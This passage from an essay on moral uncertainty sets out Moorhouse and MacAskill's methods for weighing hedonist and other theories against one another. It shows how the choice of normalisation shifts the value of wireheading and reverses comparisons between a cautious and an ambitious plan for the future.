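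One way to choose the weights is to make the gap between the *worst* and best futures equal on every theory. Suppose the worst future scores −9 on hedonism, because extreme suffering is worse than extreme pleasure is good, and −1 on the other two theories. Hedonism's scores then span 10 points and the others' span 2, so we divide each theory's scores by its span. The best future now totals 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1, and wireheading totals 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.05. Wireheading is therefore worth less than 0.05 times as much as the best future, down from 0.3. This drop comes only from our assumption about how bad the worst possible future would be.

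Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the gap in value between two extreme futures, because the results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under such a method, that discovery would have cut the influence of theories with no upper limit on value by a factor of more than a billion, which seems absurd.

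They find two other methods more plausible. One adjusts the theories so that the values of possible futures are spread equally widely on each. The other compares theories two at a time and looks for something that has the same value on both. For example, any given amount of suffering can be equally bad on a theory with no limits on value and on one that limits only how good outcomes can be, so suffering can serve as their common unit. Both methods give theories without an upper limit more influence over choices between futures that are better than extinction. Hedonism usually has no upper limit, so either method would probably raise wireheading's score.

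The method we use to compare theories can reverse practical decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we fix extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on all three of their utilitarian theories, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. If we equalise the theories' spreads, the cautious plan is only slightly better. If we compare the theories in pairs, the ambitious plan is much better.

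They also mention a reply to their conclusion that theories without limits should have more influence. Someone who held such a theory, before knowing how large the universe was, would want most of her influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, she should accept very little influence in ours. If that is right, hedonism would count for less and wireheading's score would fall again.

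Moorhouse and MacAskill call these comparisons "very thorny" and draw only tentative conclusions. It would be unwise to base a standard for acceptable utopias on a number that changes so much with the method. The component claim doesn't need such a number, because if we start with common-sense utopia and give a more pleasant life to everyone who wants one, without taking anything else away, the result is better on all three theories in the table, however we weigh them.
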